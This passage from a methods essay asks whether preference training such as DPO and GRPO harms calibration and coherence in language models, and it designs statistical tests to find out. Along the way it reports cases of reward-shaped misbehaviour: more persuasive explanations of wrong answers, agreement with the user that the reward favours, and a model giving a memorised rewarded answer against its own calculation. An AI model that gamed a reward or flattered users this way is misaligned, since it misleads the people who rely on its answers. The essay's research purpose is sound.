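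A longer history contains more evidence about the other players, so this change in behaviour isn't a contradiction. The study is useful here because each family counts as one observation, however many games its models play. At both later stages, the fall was larger than the base model's in six of the seven families. If a larger fall and a smaller one were equally likely in each family, the probability of a larger fall in at least six of the seven would be $8/128$, or about 6%, so even seven families are barely enough to establish the direction of an effect by counting alone.

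Sometimes a change appears during preference training. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had other language models judge whether answers to school mathematics problems were correct. The judges accepted some wrong answers when they saw no explanation. They caught 71.7% of these errors when shown explanations from Tülu 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, and 60.2% when the explanations came from the model after DPO. The researchers suspect that DPO made explanations of wrong answers more convincing. But the two checkpoints make different mistakes, so part of the drop could be because the errors left after DPO are harder to spot.

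### Different methods on the same data

To avoid mistaking the effects of data for the effects of method, a researcher can start several training runs from one checkpoint and use the same examples in each. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, did this with Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, including yes/no questions, school mathematics and trivia. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to a prompt against each other. Each run lasted 1,600 steps.

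They measured confidence either as the answer's rescaled probability or as the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. The last column shows the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
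| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning did much better on both measures of confidence. The objectives help to explain why. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model and for which "yes" is correct 60% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so the best probability for "yes" is 0.6. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the model gives "yes" a probability $p$, the average reward is

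$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. Only the drift penalty holds the probability down. At the optimum described earlier, the odds of "yes" grow by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$. A model that starts at 0.6 would end at 0.92 with $\beta = 0.1$, and practically at 1 with the value of 0.001 that the researchers used.

DPO has a similar effect. If "yes" is the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs, the loss is lowest when the odds of "yes" have grown by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$, or about 3,300 with the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.05. Real runs stop before the optimum, but the model's average confidence rounded to 1.000 in most bins after both GRPO and DPO, as it had in the starting model.

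Some of the experiment's results are less damning than its summary, which states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Calibration error fell under both methods, partly because accuracy rose, and GRPO barely changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. DPO lowered that separation from 0.806 to 0.785. A single recalibration map can't repair that loss, because it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence.

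The comparison is limited as evidence about RLHF for three reasons. Qwen's developer had already applied GRPO to the starting model, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of a first round of preference training after supervised fine-tuning. The rewards and preferred answers also reflected correctness instead of human taste, and for mathematics and trivia, DPO's rejected answer was an empty string, which is very different from a plausible reply that a rater liked less. Finally, the researchers measured calibration, not contradictions, so testing coherence would require running the linked questions on the same checkpoints.

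### Changing only the reward or the drift penalty

The most direct test is to change only the reward and keep the starting checkpoint, prompts, algorithm and number of steps the same. Leng and colleagues tested stated confidence this way by replacing a biased reward model with a corrected one. For contradictions, a researcher could train one copy with an ordinary reward and another with a reward that gives no credit for agreeing with the user. If rewarding agreement causes the contradictions, they should be rarer in the second copy.

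A third copy could learn from shuffled preferences, in which a coin flip decides which answer in each pair counts as better. This copy goes through the same kind of training on the same text but learns nothing about what people prefer. If it becomes as contradictory as the first copy, human preferences aren't the cause, although the training method still could be. The DPO experiments on OLMo's ability to detect injected concepts used this control.

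Varying the drift penalty tests whether more preference training produces more contradiction. Suppose the agreement bonus is 0.1, the prompt states that the user's suggestion is random, and the starting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50. At the optimum, the probabilities of "yes" are:

| $\beta$ | Change in odds for agreement | User suggests yes | User suggests no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
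| 0.20 | × 1.65 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | × 2.72 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | × 7.39 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

A steady increase of this kind would be good evidence that the reward is responsible. But a weaker penalty also lets accuracy, length and style change more, and it sharpens the answer probabilities, so the researcher has to fit a new recalibration map for each value of $\beta$ before comparing the contradictions. Removing the bonus at a fixed $\beta$ is a cleaner test, because it should eliminate the gap while changing little else in the training.

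### An accidental experiment with wrong answer keys

Developers sometimes change a reward by mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes what may be such a case, a behaviour Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one training transcript, the model repeatedly calculated that a triangle's area was 24 cm² but kept writing 48. It wrote that it was typing 48 by accident and that a demon was to blame, and finally gave 48 as its answer.

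The correct answer was 24, but the answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded 48 more highly. Anthropic traced the model's answer to an internal feature that promoted "48" and was active while the model read the problem. A second tool, which describes activations in words, returned descriptions of a classic geometry problem with 48 as its standard answer. The model had apparently memorised the rewarded answer and could still calculate the right one.

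Anthropic confirmed that the reward was faulty in this case and reported that thrashing often occurred on problems with wrong labels. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview revised the explanation because thrashing also occurred elsewhere, such as when the model was writing variable names in code. This suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause it. Anthropic estimated that thrashing affected about 0.01% of training transcripts for Mythos Preview, around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. In most cases the model recovered and gave the correct output.

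This revision doesn't rule out wrong labels as a cause. Suppose that 10,000 of a million transcripts involve a wrong label, and that thrashing appears in 30 of those and in 70 of the 990,000 with correct labels. Most thrashing then occurs without a wrong label, but it is about 42 times as common in transcripts with one (0.3% versus about 0.007%).

If labelling errors occur more or less at random, we can treat them as a natural experiment. The researcher would compare how often the model thrashes on mislabelled problems and on correctly labelled problems of similar difficulty. The problems should be matched for difficulty because people may mislabel difficult problems more often, and those problems could cause confused reasoning even when the answer key is correct. Anthropic's accounts of the behaviour don't include the two rates, so for now the evidence is one well-documented transcript and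 a reported pattern.

The faulty reward came from an answer key for a mathematics problem, so this is a case of reinforcement learning on a checkable task rather than preference training. Anthropic also used RLHF on Opus 4.6, but nothing in the transcript suggests that it contributed. The case does show how a reward that conflicts with a model's own calculation can leave the model with both answers. A rater who consistently prefers a popular misconception could create the same conflict, but that would need a separate test.

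### A worked study

Suppose a researcher has a base model and its checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. She also trains a control model by giving the supervised checkpoint more supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the DPO pairs. She asks every model the same sets of linked questions, recalibrates the answers, and counts a set as contradictory if its answers break a rule of probability by more than 0.1. She then calculates each model's share of contradictory sets minus the share expected from noise alone. All the numbers in this example are invented.

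| Checkpoint | Residual contradiction |
|---|---|
| Base | 12% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more of it on the preferred answers | 15.5% |

The DPO model is 4 points worse than the base model, but 3 of those points were there before DPO began, so DPO added 1. The control model also got half a point worse from further training on the preferred answers alone. Only the other half point comes from preference training, which is learning from the comparison between better and worse answers. For a developer who wants to know the total effect of adding a DPO stage, the relevant figure is the full point.

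The control is fair only if the two runs are otherwise similar. They should use the same preferred answers and end up about equally far from the supervised checkpoint in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Otherwise a difference could come from the amount of training. She should also confirm that raters prefer the DPO model's answers to the control model's, because we couldn't learn much about the side effects of a preference stage that had no effect on the model's replies.

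Small differences between percentages require many questions. For two checkpoints with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of item sets each needs is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The constant 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 12% from 15%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1056 + 0.1275)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}030$$

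so the researcher needs about 2,000 item sets per checkpoint. An item set is a whole group of linked questions. If each has three questions and she repeats each question five times, that is about 30,000 replies from each model.

The formula assumes that the two checkpoints answer different sets. On that assumption, distinguishing 15.5% from 16% would take about 83,000 sets per checkpoint. With 2,000 sets per checkpoint, the 95% interval for the estimated half-point increase runs from about −1.8 to 2.8 points, so preference training might have reduced contradictions or increased them by several times the estimated amount.

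Using the same item sets for every checkpoint helps a great deal, because difficult sets then affect both models alike. What matters is how often the two models differ on a set. If $d$ is the share of sets on which exactly one of them is contradictory, the required number becomes

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[d - (p_2 - p_1)^2\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

If the base and supervised models differ on 9% of the sets, the researcher needs about 780 sets instead of 2,000. If the DPO and control models differ on only 3%, she needs about 9,400 sets to detect the half-point difference, and with 2,000 sets the interval for that difference narrows to between −0.3 and 1.3 points.

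Asking more questions can't remove the variation between training runs. Two DPO runs on the same data will produce slightly different models if the examples come in a different order. If the resulting contradiction rates have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between one DPO run and one control run has a standard deviation of 0.85 points, which is larger than the half-point effect. Detecting that effect would take about 23 runs of each kind. Published checkpoints usually include only one run per stage, which is another reason to repeat the comparison across model families.

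### Results that would refute the claim

Almost any result can seem to support the hypothesis if researchers decide what counts as support after seeing the data. A researcher who finds no contradictions in answers to ordinary questions could try questions that include a user's opinion, then try another threshold, and report whichever comparison showed an increase. Before testing any checkpoint, the researcher should therefore publish the questions, the threshold, the form of the recalibration map and how they will handle refusals. The questions should include both neutral ones and ones with a random suggestion from the user.

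She also has to state how large an effect the claim predicts. "RLHF makes models incoherent" can survive any measurement if an increase of a hundredth of a point would confirm it. Suppose the researcher specifies that preference training must add at least 2 points of residual contradiction compared with the supervised control. These results would count against the claim:

1. The whole 95% interval for the difference between the DPO and control models lies below 2 points.
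2. The increase is there before recalibration but disappears afterwards, which would make it a calibration error.
3. Shuffled preferences produce as large an increase as real ones. This would refute the version that blames what people prefer, but not the version that blames the training method.
4. Contradictions don't become rarer when the researcher removes the suspected bonus from the reward. This would refute only the explanation that blames that bonus.

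With 2,000 unpaired sets, the invented study would leave the claim undecided because its interval extends to 2.8 points. Pairing the sets would lower that upper limit to 1.3 points, which would refute the claim for those two trained models. To extend the conclusion to the training method, the researcher has to include the variation between runs. If five runs of each kind still showed an average difference of half a point, the interval would be roughly −0.6 to 1.6 points, which would rule out an effect of 2 points for this model and this data.
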